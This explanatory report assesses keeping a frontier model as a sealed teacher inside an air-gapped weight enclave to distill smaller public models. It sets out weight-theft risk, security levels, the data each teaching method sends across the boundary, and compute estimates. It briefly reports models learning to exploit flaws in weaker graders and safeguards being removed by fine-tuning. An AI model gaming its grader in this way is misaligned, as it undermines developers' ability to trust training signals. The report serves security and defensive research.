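# Running a sealed teacher model to train smaller models: how large the workload is and how far it exposes the weights

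## What is a sealed teacher, and why does it have to keep running?

A sealed teacher is an AI model that its developer keeps in an isolated facility, closed to the public, and uses to help train smaller models. The developer releases the smaller models and sells access to them. The idea comes from efforts to prevent the theft of advanced AI models. With a sealed teacher, a company could profit from its best model without giving outsiders access to it.

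### Weights, and what a thief gains

A large language model works by doing arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the output is good. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. RAND, an American research organization, estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that three words make about four tokens. Inference means running a trained model, either to produce new tokens or to score existing ones.

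Nearly everything a model gains from training is stored in its weights, which are a file. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it hard but possible to smuggle out. A thief who succeeds gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. RAND counted only two other things a thief needs. One is computing power for inference, which costs much less than training. The other is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves.

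Losing the weights is permanent. Although a company can cancel a stolen password or close an abusive customer's account, it cannot recall a copied file or switch off a model running on someone else's machines. An attacker can also soon remove the model's trained refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites work in which researchers removed such safeguards by fine-tuning the model (a short extra round of training) on relatively few examples, while keeping its full capabilities.

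The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The public record may be missing thefts, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

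### Teachers and students

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models, because a small model is cheaper to run and easier to use. Toner told the senators that Google's Gemini Flash models are students of larger Gemini models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives other examples, including Google's Gemma 3 and the compact models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the practical gains as lower inference costs, faster answers and models small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

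In much of this work, the teacher now writes synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written or rewritten. A teacher can also supply the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, or grade a student's answers, a use that LawAI, a legal research institute, places alongside distillation.

A student is a different model from its teacher, with its own weights. Toner stressed that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, but lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own. The case for sealing a teacher depends on this difference between the two models, because a thief who copies the student still doesn't have the teacher's weights.

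Outsiders can also distill a teacher if they can query it. Toner cites an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, in what Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that newer methods have cut the data harvested this way by around 90 to 99 percent. Sealing the teacher goes further by giving outsiders no account through which to query it directly, but they can still distill the students on public sale.

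### Security levels, and a layout for the highest

Protecting a system against an amateur hacker is very different from protecting it against a foreign intelligence service. RAND defined five security levels by the attacks a system should be able to stop, to give companies and governments a common scale.

| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
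| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Skilled individuals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first |

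RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely" stop the attacks in question, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that the system can stop them. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to achieve it. The experts it consulted disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

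The most detailed public plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March. The draft is meant to defend against an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who may spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

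Its layout puts one isolated area inside another. The outer area, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside world. It can span several sites, including offices in other cities, if encrypted links join them and every site meets the same physical standard. Researchers work on this network and can try out new code there. Less sensitive models also run on it, as do AI-generated experiments in confined environments.

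The SL5 Network contains weight enclaves, which hold the weights of a protected model and every system that needs to read them, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or research into how the model works internally. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network cable may link one enclave directly to another. Only software that has been tested and cryptographically signed may run inside, so researchers cannot write and run code there on the spot. Requests and results cross the boundary through controlled connections, and an upload limit sets a hard cap on how much data can leave in a given time.

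### The proposal, and why it is live

Thiergart and colleagues do not propose a sealed teacher, but one would fit easily into their layout. The strongest model would stay in a weight enclave and help train smaller models, and the developer would deploy only the smaller ones. Thiergart and colleagues do suggest a similar division of labor for research, in which the protected model sends out high-level experiment plans and less capable models elsewhere on the SL5 Network carry them out. A student model meant for customers must leave the SL5 Network entirely, because the public cannot reach anything on it.

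Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes an older, related scheme. A strong model runs in an inner data center, and a weaker model, trained to imitate it, runs both inside and outside that center. The developer picks a weaker model whose theft it could tolerate. But the weaker model serves only to help compress the strong model's answers, which still go to paying customers. A sealed teacher's answers don't go to customers, who use the student instead.

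That is a real sacrifice, and until recently it would have seemed odd for an AI company to consider it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 24, reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff and outside researchers are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and some also question whether to train new ones. One option the article describes is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and other fields. This is close to the sealed-teacher proposal, but it does not require the products to run on distilled students.

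Such models already exist. A Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes charts that Anthropic published in early December, which plot three unreleased internal models dated August, September and November. On Anthropic's own measure of general capability, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a narrow lead may earn more by keeping its best model and selling what it builds with it. The article concedes that this would probably wreck the company's income from selling model access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea, saying that he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands" and that concentrated power over AI was terrifying. A commentary in Palladium asks whether it is in the interest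 of the United States for Anthropic to sell its next model at all if foreign rivals can distill any model on public sale.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to how it uses its own models. Part of the worry is about what a powerful model might do inside the company, which securing the weights doesn't address. The remark also applies to theft. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls internal models high-value targets, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* warns that internal models built to automate AI research or provide training data could help Chinese developers create their next generation of models. A sealed teacher provides training data, so it is still worth stealing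 after it is taken off the market.

### A locked file and a working model

Protecting the weights would be much easier if the developer only had to store them. It could encrypt the file, put the disks in a vault and disconnect everything. RAND's benchmark for SL5 comes close to this, with stored weights on a completely isolated network and strict rules on moving data out of the room. But RAND makes an exception for "production use" and says that supporting working models at SL5 will take more research and development.

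A teacher model can't stay in storage, because it has to run to train smaller models. Its weights have to be loaded onto accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, and a large model needs many of them at once. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends linked groups of 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Encryption protects the weights in storage and as they move between chips, but they have to be unencrypted during the calculation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat the computing cores as attractive targets for physical attack.

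The working teacher also needs a supply of inputs, such as questions to answer, documents to rewrite or student answers to grade, and its outputs have to reach the student. Unlike a vault, it needs data to move both in and out.

RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal deployment, public access over the internet, and installation on another organization's premises. Sealing a model rules out the last two. The risk that remains is the residual exposure, which arises wherever the model still runs and wherever its outputs go. Even if the model were never used to teach a student, some machines would hold its weights, because the developer had to train it and will probably want to use it for research. Thiergart and colleagues expect research use to become worth more to a leading company than serving customers.

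RAND assumed that frontier models must be available online almost constantly, and noted how much this limits the ways to isolate them. A sealed teacher is less constrained because no customer is waiting for its replies. Its operators can prepare work in advance, run it in batches and hold back the results for inspection, at least where the training method tolerates a delay. How much exposure remains depends on how much computing and data traffic it takes to teach a student, and on which parts of the isolation the developer has to weaken to allow that work.

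## What does a teacher produce for its students?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software tools, from a much smaller set of examples and from feedback on its own attempts. A teacher can contribute to both stages. It can write pretraining text and worked solutions, grade answers, supply soft targets for existing text, or score a student's own writing token by token.

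These jobs send different data across the enclave's boundary. Some need only the teacher's text, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) calls training on that text hard distillation. Soft distillation needs the teacher's logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Many companies don't show logits to customers, but a developer can access its own model's logits.

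The jobs also differ in timing. The teacher can run a job as a batch only if the developer can collect all the inputs in advance. If the inputs depend on what the student has just learned, data must cross the boundary in both directions while the student trains.

### Rewritten and new pretraining text

Much web text is badly organized, and a teacher can rewrite a page as a tutorial, a list of questions and answers, or a math problem with its solution. The enclave receives documents and instructions and outputs ordinary text. This text doesn't depend on the student, so the teacher can generate all of it before the student's training begins.

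Teachers can produce very large amounts of rewritten text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset for which an earlier team rephrased two trillion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion more to test which choices make rewritten text useful. In each test, they trained a small model from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

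The format of the rewritten text mattered most. Turning pages into math problems raised the average score to 15.31, compared with 13.77 for the best collection of ordinary web text. The rewriting model's size hardly mattered once it had a billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight). The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 produced slightly worse training text than the one-billion version. The pattern held for a larger student with 6.2 billion parameters. Increasing the rewriting model from 270 million parameters to a billion added 2.46 points, while going from a billion to 12 billion added only 0.21. A bigger rewriting model did help with one elaborate prompt, which asks the model to plan its rewrite first.

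A developer therefore has little reason to use a sealed teacher for plain rewriting, because a small model outside the enclave can do it. The experiments don't show whether a frontier model could add more by writing new material from its own knowledge. Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories written by the open model Mixtral, scored only 10.33 in the same tests, but Mixtral is far weaker than the best models of 2026.

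### Worked solutions with reasoning

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. A developer can give such a model a set of problems, keep the good solutions and train a student to imitate them. The problems enter the enclave and the model's text leaves it, again as a batch.

The best-known case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek used R1 to curate about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems, and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. These students got no reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and learns from how well they score, but fine-tuning on the samples still gave them much of R1's skill. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek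 trained with extensive reinforcement learning instead of R1's samples solved 47 percent.

The chip maker NVIDIA describes a larger effort in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write four solutions to each science problem, 16 to the harder ones, and ten to each programming problem. A different model judged the science and math solutions. NVIDIA kept about 545,000 accepted solutions from about 95,000 math problems. It used the final mix of 40 billion tokens to train a specialist model, which became one of the teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A developer with a sealed teacher could do this filtering inside the enclave, so that only the accepted solutions had to leave.

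Some tasks take more than one reply. A coding agent issues a command to a sandbox, which is an isolated test computer, reads the result and decides what to do next. NVIDIA let its software engineering specialist model take up to 200 such turns per task during training. A teacher that demonstrates such work needs a live exchange with the sandbox, although the developer can record the sessions long before the student trains on them. If the sandboxes ran on the wider SL5 Network, as AI-generated experiments do in the layout of Thiergart and colleagues, commands and results would cross the enclave's boundary at every turn.

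### Grades and preference labels

A teacher can also judge work it didn't write. It reads an answer and returns a score, or reads two answers and picks the better one. Ordinary software can check a numerical answer or run a program against tests, but it can't judge an essay or advice. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek uses a "generative reward model", which assesses an answer against a written list of criteria (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). NVIDIA's version scores each of two answers and also ranks them.

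When the teacher grades a student's answer, the question, the answer and any criteria enter the enclave. Only a few numbers have to leave, because the teacher's written reasoning can stay inside, so grading sends less out of the enclave than any other teacher task. A developer who wants to filter a finished dataset can run the grading as a batch. But in reinforcement learning, the student's answers change as it improves, and training can't continue until the new answers are graded.

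NVIDIA's experience is a reason to use the strongest available model as the grader. As its models became more capable, they increasingly learned to exploit flaws in the grader, particularly when the grader was smaller or less capable than they were. Graders that reason before they judge reduced the problem, but many failures remained, so NVIDIA built a larger grader of this kind from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. DeepSeek instead trained the model to grade its own work, so a separate, stronger grader is useful but not always necessary.

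### Soft targets for existing text

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Recent vocabularies hold about 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Ordinary pretraining uses only the token that came next as the target. With soft targets, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

The distillation loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

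loss = Σ T(w) × ln( T(w) / S(w) )

T(w) and S(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token w after the same preceding text, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives a shorter form, −Σ T(w) × ln S(w), which differs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so training on either one changes the student in the same way.

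Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". The table gives each model's probabilities for the next word. The last two columns show how one training step pushes the student's score for each word. The push is proportional to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push if the text continues with "cup" | Push from soft targets |
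|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| mug | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| lake | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The loss is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30), or about 0.22. If the student saw only the word "cup", training would lower the probability of "mug" along with that of "lake", even though "mug" is also a good continuation. The soft targets raise the probability of "mug". A large body of text that followed the teacher's probabilities would have the same effect on average, because some of the sentences would end in "mug", but the teacher provides that average at a single position.

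Researchers don't agree on why distillation works as well as it does. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations, including the information in the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong tokens and a reduction of noise in training. The paper's experiments used teachers and students of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary pretraining when a teacher already existed and the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rose with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary pretraining matched distillation.

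A sealed teacher meets the first condition, since the developer would have built it anyway. But Busbridge and colleagues observed that improving the teacher can eventually make the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate the teacher well. A very strong teacher may therefore be a poor match for a very small student.

The developer sends existing text into the enclave and gets back a set of probabilities for each token, called soft targets. Because the text is fixed, the developer can compute the soft targets once and store them. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that storing them takes the teacher out of the student's training loop. The enclave therefore needs no live connection to the machines that train the student.

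Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take far more space than the text itself, so developers keep only some of them. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller models on "k-sparse" targets, which contain values for only k tokens at each position. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), this still multiplied the storage and data flow by k, but Google considered the gain in quality worth the increase.

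For Gemma 3, Google sampled 256 tokens at each position from a vocabulary of 262,000, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It then set the probabilities of all the other tokens to zero and rescaled those of the sampled tokens to add up to one (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach to pretraining.

Cutting the list loses some information. In the tea example, keeping only the top two words would give "cup" 0.63 and "mug" 0.37, and would teach the student that "lake" is impossible. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* cites two earlier studies in which heavy cuts produced weaker students than the full probabilities did. A larger k can therefore produce a better student, but it also sends more data out of the enclave.

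### On-policy distillation

Soft targets on existing text teach the student to continue text it didn't write. In use, the student has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation trains it to do this by having the student generate text and the teacher score it.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at the Chinese company Xiaomi. The student first writes answers to a batch of prompts. A teacher then reads each finished answer and returns the probability it would have given to each token, without writing any text itself. The training system compares these probabilities with the student's own and adjusts the student, which then answers the next batch.

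In its simplest form, the method needs one number per token. The student's score for a word is ln T(w) − ln S(w). In the tea example, the student would receive +0.18 for writing "cup", +0.56 for "mug" and −1.79 for "lake", so the strongest signal is to write "lake" less often. The average score, weighted by the student's probability of choosing each word, is −0.33. Without the minus sign, this average is the reverse KL divergence, the distillation loss with the teacher and student swapped.

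A single number per token is a noisy signal, however, and DeepSeek found that it often made training unstable. The teacher can return more numbers for each token. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a recipe for models that reason about images and video, teachers return values for their 32 most likely tokens, while DeepSeek compares values across the full vocabulary.

Sending logits for the full vocabulary at every token would be impractical, so DeepSeek instead sends the teacher's hidden state, the list of numbers produced by the model's last layer. A final block of weights, the output head, normally turns this list into logits. For a teacher shaped like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the hidden state holds 7,168 numbers, compared with about 128,000 logits. The training system then applies its own copy of the output head to recover all the logits. The American developer Reflection AI uses the same method, according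 to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

This shortcut is poorly suited to a sealed teacher. If the student trains outside the enclave, a copy of the teacher's output head, which is part of its weights, has to leave. In a model shaped like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the output head would hold roughly 0.9 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters. Nobody could run the teacher with those parameters alone, but the developer would still have to break the rule that weights stay inside. Sending the top few probabilities instead avoids this.

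#### How live the exchange has to be

Throughout the training run, the student's latest answers have to reach the teacher and the scores have to come back. Reflection AI's student wrote 4,096 answers per step, with up to 256,000 tokens in each exchange. NVIDIA's student wrote 1,024 answers per step, each up to 192,000 tokens long.

Training can tolerate some delay in the teacher's scores. Ma and colleagues run each teacher as a separate service outside the student's training system and send it every answer as soon as it is complete. The teacher scores that answer while the student is still writing others, so scoring added almost no time to their runs. In *M3OPD-Reasoner*, the student may train on answers written by a version of itself up to two updates old. NVIDIA and Reflection AI also let the student keep learning while older answers are still being processed. But if operators held every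 set of scores for days to inspect it, the student would have to stop and wait, or learn from scores for text it would no longer write.

The separate service suits a sealed teacher because only answers and scores have to pass between it and the training system. DeepSeek's arrangement is less suitable because it keeps the weights of all its teachers in shared storage and loads them on demand. This works well inside one company's cluster but would put a sealed teacher's weights within reach of many more machines.

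#### Learning from several teachers

Many developers now use on-policy distillation to combine specialists. They train separate copies of a model to excel in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, then distill them all into one student. Xiaomi described the approach in January in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4 and entirely replaced a mixed reinforcement learning stage of its earlier process with this method. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds similar designs in two more model families, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

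The training system usually picks a teacher by task. Reflection AI has two teachers, one for reasoning and agent work and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The first scores all math and coding answers, the second scores all safety answers, and they split the instruction-following answers evenly. NVIDIA distilled four specialist models into *Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). It did this in two stages after finding that some abilities peaked within a few steps and then declined, so this kind of training needs close monitoring.

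Ma and colleagues measured how much a student gains from the live exchange with its teacher. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then compared ways of combining them into one student, on a scale where 0 is the untrained student's performance and 1 is the specialists'. On-policy distillation reached 0.94. Fine-tuning the student on the specialists' written answers, which a teacher could supply as a batch, reached 0.82. The gap was widest in software engineering, where on-policy distillation scored about 0.95 and fine-tuning about 0.65. On instruction following, fine-tuning produced a student that slightly outperformed the specialist.

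Reflection AI also found that fine-tuning its student on text from both experts didn't fully recover their performance, so it used on-policy distillation to recover the rest. A developer that limited its sealed teacher to batch work would therefore keep most of the benefit, but could lose a good deal on complex tasks.

These results may not transfer fully to a sealed teacher. Ma and colleagues started their specialists and student from the same model, and found this critical for stable training. NVIDIA had poor results with teachers whose training had been very different, and had to fine-tune the student briefly on the teachers' kind of data first. A sealed teacher would probably be much larger than its students and might have a different training history. Sharing a vocabulary would also be simplest, because the teacher could then score the student's tokens directly.

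Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 2025, are a closer match. Alibaba distilled the small models from two larger ones, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. The Qwen3 Technical Report compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning for a student with 8 billion parameters, with both methods starting from the same point. Reinforcement learning raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 hours of chip time. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours. A much larger teacher can therefore work well, at least within one family of models.

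### Teachers that stayed unreleased

Using a model as a teacher without selling access to it has some precedent. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which it had trained with soft targets from Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters. Meta announced Behemoth while still training it and has not released it.

Meta called its method codistillation. For most of the student's training text, the soft targets were probabilities that Behemoth had to compute anyway during its own pretraining, so the same computation served both models. Meta ran Behemoth separately on text that only the student needed. The training loss combined the soft targets with the actual next tokens and changed the balance between them over time. If a developer did this with a sealed teacher, soft targets would leave the enclave while the teacher was still training, unless the developer stored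 them inside it for later.

The evidence for a second case is much weaker. In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but chose not to release it, and instead used it to generate synthetic data and reward signals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that training 3.5 Sonnet had not involved a larger or more expensive model in any way, "contrary to some rumors".

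The Sonnet story is not a reliable example of a hidden teacher, because the report offered no public evidence and Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied it on the record. But he was talking only about that model, which he said was trained nine to twelve months before his statement. That timing fits the first version, from June 2024, better than the upgrade Anthropic released under the same name in October. His statement doesn't show how Anthropic trained its later models.

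The table below sets out what each kind of teacher work would send across the enclave's boundary, assuming that the student trains outside it.

| Teacher work | What enters the enclave | What leaves the enclave | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or new pretraining text | Documents or topics, with instructions | Text | Batch |
| Worked solutions | Problems; for agent tasks, also results from a sandbox | Reasoning and answers; for agent tasks, also commands | Batch, but agent tasks need a live link to the sandbox |
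| Grades and preference labels | Questions, student answers and grading criteria | A score or ranking for each answer | Batch for filtering data; live for reinforcement learning |
| Soft targets for existing text | Text | The identities and probabilities of k tokens at each position | Batch |
| On-policy distillation | Prompts and the student's latest answers | One or more probabilities per token, or a hidden state | Live, with some delay allowed |

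## How much computing does the teacher's work take?

Teaching a student takes much less computing than training the teacher did or serving it to the public would. The biggest job is supplying soft targets for all of a student's pretraining text, which a developer may not need to do.

### Counting operations

Engineers measure this work in operations, which are single multiplications or additions. When a model processes a token, each parameter it uses takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so one pass through the model, called a forward pass, takes about 2 operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about 4 more operations per parameter, for a total of about 6 per token.

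Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Only these active parameters count toward the cost:

running a model = 2 × N × D

training a model = 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. To supply soft targets for a student's training text, the teacher makes one forward pass over every token the student trains on. The cost of this scoring, relative to the student's own training, is

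(2 × N_teacher × D) / (6 × N_student × D) = N_teacher / (3 × N_student)

The number of tokens cancels out, so only the sizes of the two models matter. Scoring takes as much computing as training the student if the teacher is three times the student's size, and 3.3 times as much if the teacher is ten times the student's size.

These rules leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computing in longer texts. Busbridge and colleagues replaced the factor of 2N with a more exact expression because they were studying small models with long inputs, where the error is large. The error is modest for a big teacher reading web pages, but the rules would understate the computing needed to score an answer of 200,000 tokens.

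### The worked example

Suppose a developer has trained a teacher model on 60 trillion tokens. Its weight file is 2 TB, or about 2 trillion parameters at one byte each, and 200 billion of those parameters are active for each token. The student has 20 billion active parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Both models are invented, but the teacher is not much larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

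Training the teacher took 6 × 200 billion × 60 trillion operations, or 7.2 × 10^25. Training the student takes 2.4 × 10^24. Having the teacher score all 20 trillion of the student's tokens takes 8 × 10^24 operations, which is 3.3 times the student's training and 11 percent of the teacher's. Having the teacher write 500 billion tokens of new text takes 2 × 10^23, or 0.3 percent of its own training. The Chinese company Z.ai generated that many tokens of reasoning to train its GLM-4.5 models, according to Hugging Face.

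### Why writing is slower than scoring

Counting operations understates the accelerator time that writing takes, because accelerators write text much less efficiently than they score it. An accelerator has to fetch the weights from its memory to use them. When the teacher scores a text, all the tokens already exist, so the accelerator can fetch the weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. When the teacher writes, each token depends on the one before, so the accelerator has to fetch the weights again for every new token.

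The H100, an accelerator that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. A model with one-byte weights does only 2 operations per byte when it writes a single document, so the chip would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting. Operators recover much of this time by having the model write many documents at once, because each fetched weight is then used for all of them. But memory must also hold the model's record of the text so far for every unfinished document, which limits how many can be written at once.

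The worked example assumes that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second when scoring and training, about 40 percent of its peak speed, and 5 × 10^13 when writing. Two real jobs support the slower figure. When Hugging Face tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for bulk work, the model wrote 6,117 tokens a second on each H100. It has about 5 billion active parameters, so that comes to 6 × 10^13 operations a second. Niklaus and colleagues list an earlier dataset, REWIRE, for which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 400 billion tokens in about 352,000 hours of H100 time, or 4.4 × 10^13 operations a second. Both figures leave out the computing the models did to read the source documents.

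The table converts the worked example to accelerators running nonstop for 90 days.

| Job | Operations | Operations per second, per accelerator | Accelerators for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher on 60 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^14 | 23,000 |
| Train the student on 20 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^14 | 770 |
| Score the student's 20 trillion tokens | 8 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^14 | 2,600 |
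| Write 500 billion tokens | 2 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^13 | 500 |

Writing takes one-fortieth as many operations as scoring, but one-fifth as many accelerators. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, as Hugging Face assumes, scoring would cost about $17 million and writing about $3 million, compared with $150 million for training the teacher.

Scoring and writing together need about 3,100 accelerators, or 13 percent of the number that trained the teacher over the same length of time. If the developer trained the teacher inside a weight enclave, the enclave would already have enough capacity for the teaching.

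These results change in proportion to the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Change to the worked example | Accelerators for 90 days |
|---|---|
| Score only a tenth of the student's text | 260 |
| Score all of it with a teacher twice as large | 5,100 |
| Score all of it in 30 days instead of 90 | 7,700 (for 30 days) |
| Write at 2 × 10^13 operations a second | 1,300 |
| Write four solutions for each one kept | 2,100 |
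| Write 10 trillion tokens | 10,300 |

The writing speed is the least certain assumption. Nobody has published a speed for a teacher of this size, and a 2 TB model has to run across many linked accelerators, which spend some of their time exchanging data. Newer accelerators are faster than the H100, which would reduce every figure in both tables. Software settings also matter. By changing how it spread gpt-oss-120b across chips and grouped its requests, Hugging Face cut the time to write 10 billion tokens from 885 GPU-hours to 454. (A GPU-hour is one accelerator running for an hour.)

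Rejected drafts can easily multiply the computing the teacher needs. If a developer keeps a quarter of what its teacher writes, the teacher must write 2 trillion tokens to yield 500 billion usable ones.

The live tasks need less computing. In on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores the student's answers. At Reflection AI's scale of 4,096 answers per step and up to 256,000 tokens per exchange, the teacher would score at most about a trillion tokens over a thousand steps. That would occupy about 135 accelerators for 90 days, or somewhat more once attention is included. Grading needs a similar amount: if the teacher graded 100 million answers, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each, it would need about 170 accelerators. But these tasks have to keep pace with the student, so a developer might need more machines for a shorter time.

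### Whether to score all the pretraining text

Scoring the full 20 trillion tokens takes most of the computing, so it matters whether the student improves enough to justify it. Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, wrote the most detailed study of this question. They fitted formulas to the results of experiments with small models trained on up to 512 billion tokens.

Their cost formula has a term for each of the three things a developer might pay for:

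total = 3 × F_S × D_S + a × F_T × D_S + b × 3 × F_T × D_T

F_S and F_T are the number of operations per token in one forward pass of the student and the teacher. D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's scoring and the third is the teacher's training. The switches a and b are each 1 if the developer has to count the work they apply to and 0 if it doesn't.

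| Situation | a | b | Total in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soft targets cost nothing extra | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| The teacher exists, but scoring costs extra | 1 | 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| The teacher needs training, and stored soft targets serve many students | 0 | 1 | 7.4 × 10^25 |
| The teacher needs training and scores for one student | 1 | 1 | 8.2 × 10^25 |

A sealed teacher usually belongs in the second row, because the developer built it for other reasons. Meta came close to the first row with Llama 4 Behemoth by reusing probabilities that Behemoth computed during its own training. A developer can also approach the first row by storing the soft targets and training several students on the same text. With five students of the worked example's size, each student's share of the scoring would take two-thirds as much computing as its own training, instead of 3.3 times as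 much.

The study judges models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a lower loss is better. Its central formula predicts the loss of a distilled student:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c0) × [1 + (L_T / (d1 × L_0))^(1/f1)]^(−c1 × f1) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size, and L_0 is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their experiments. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 percent, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

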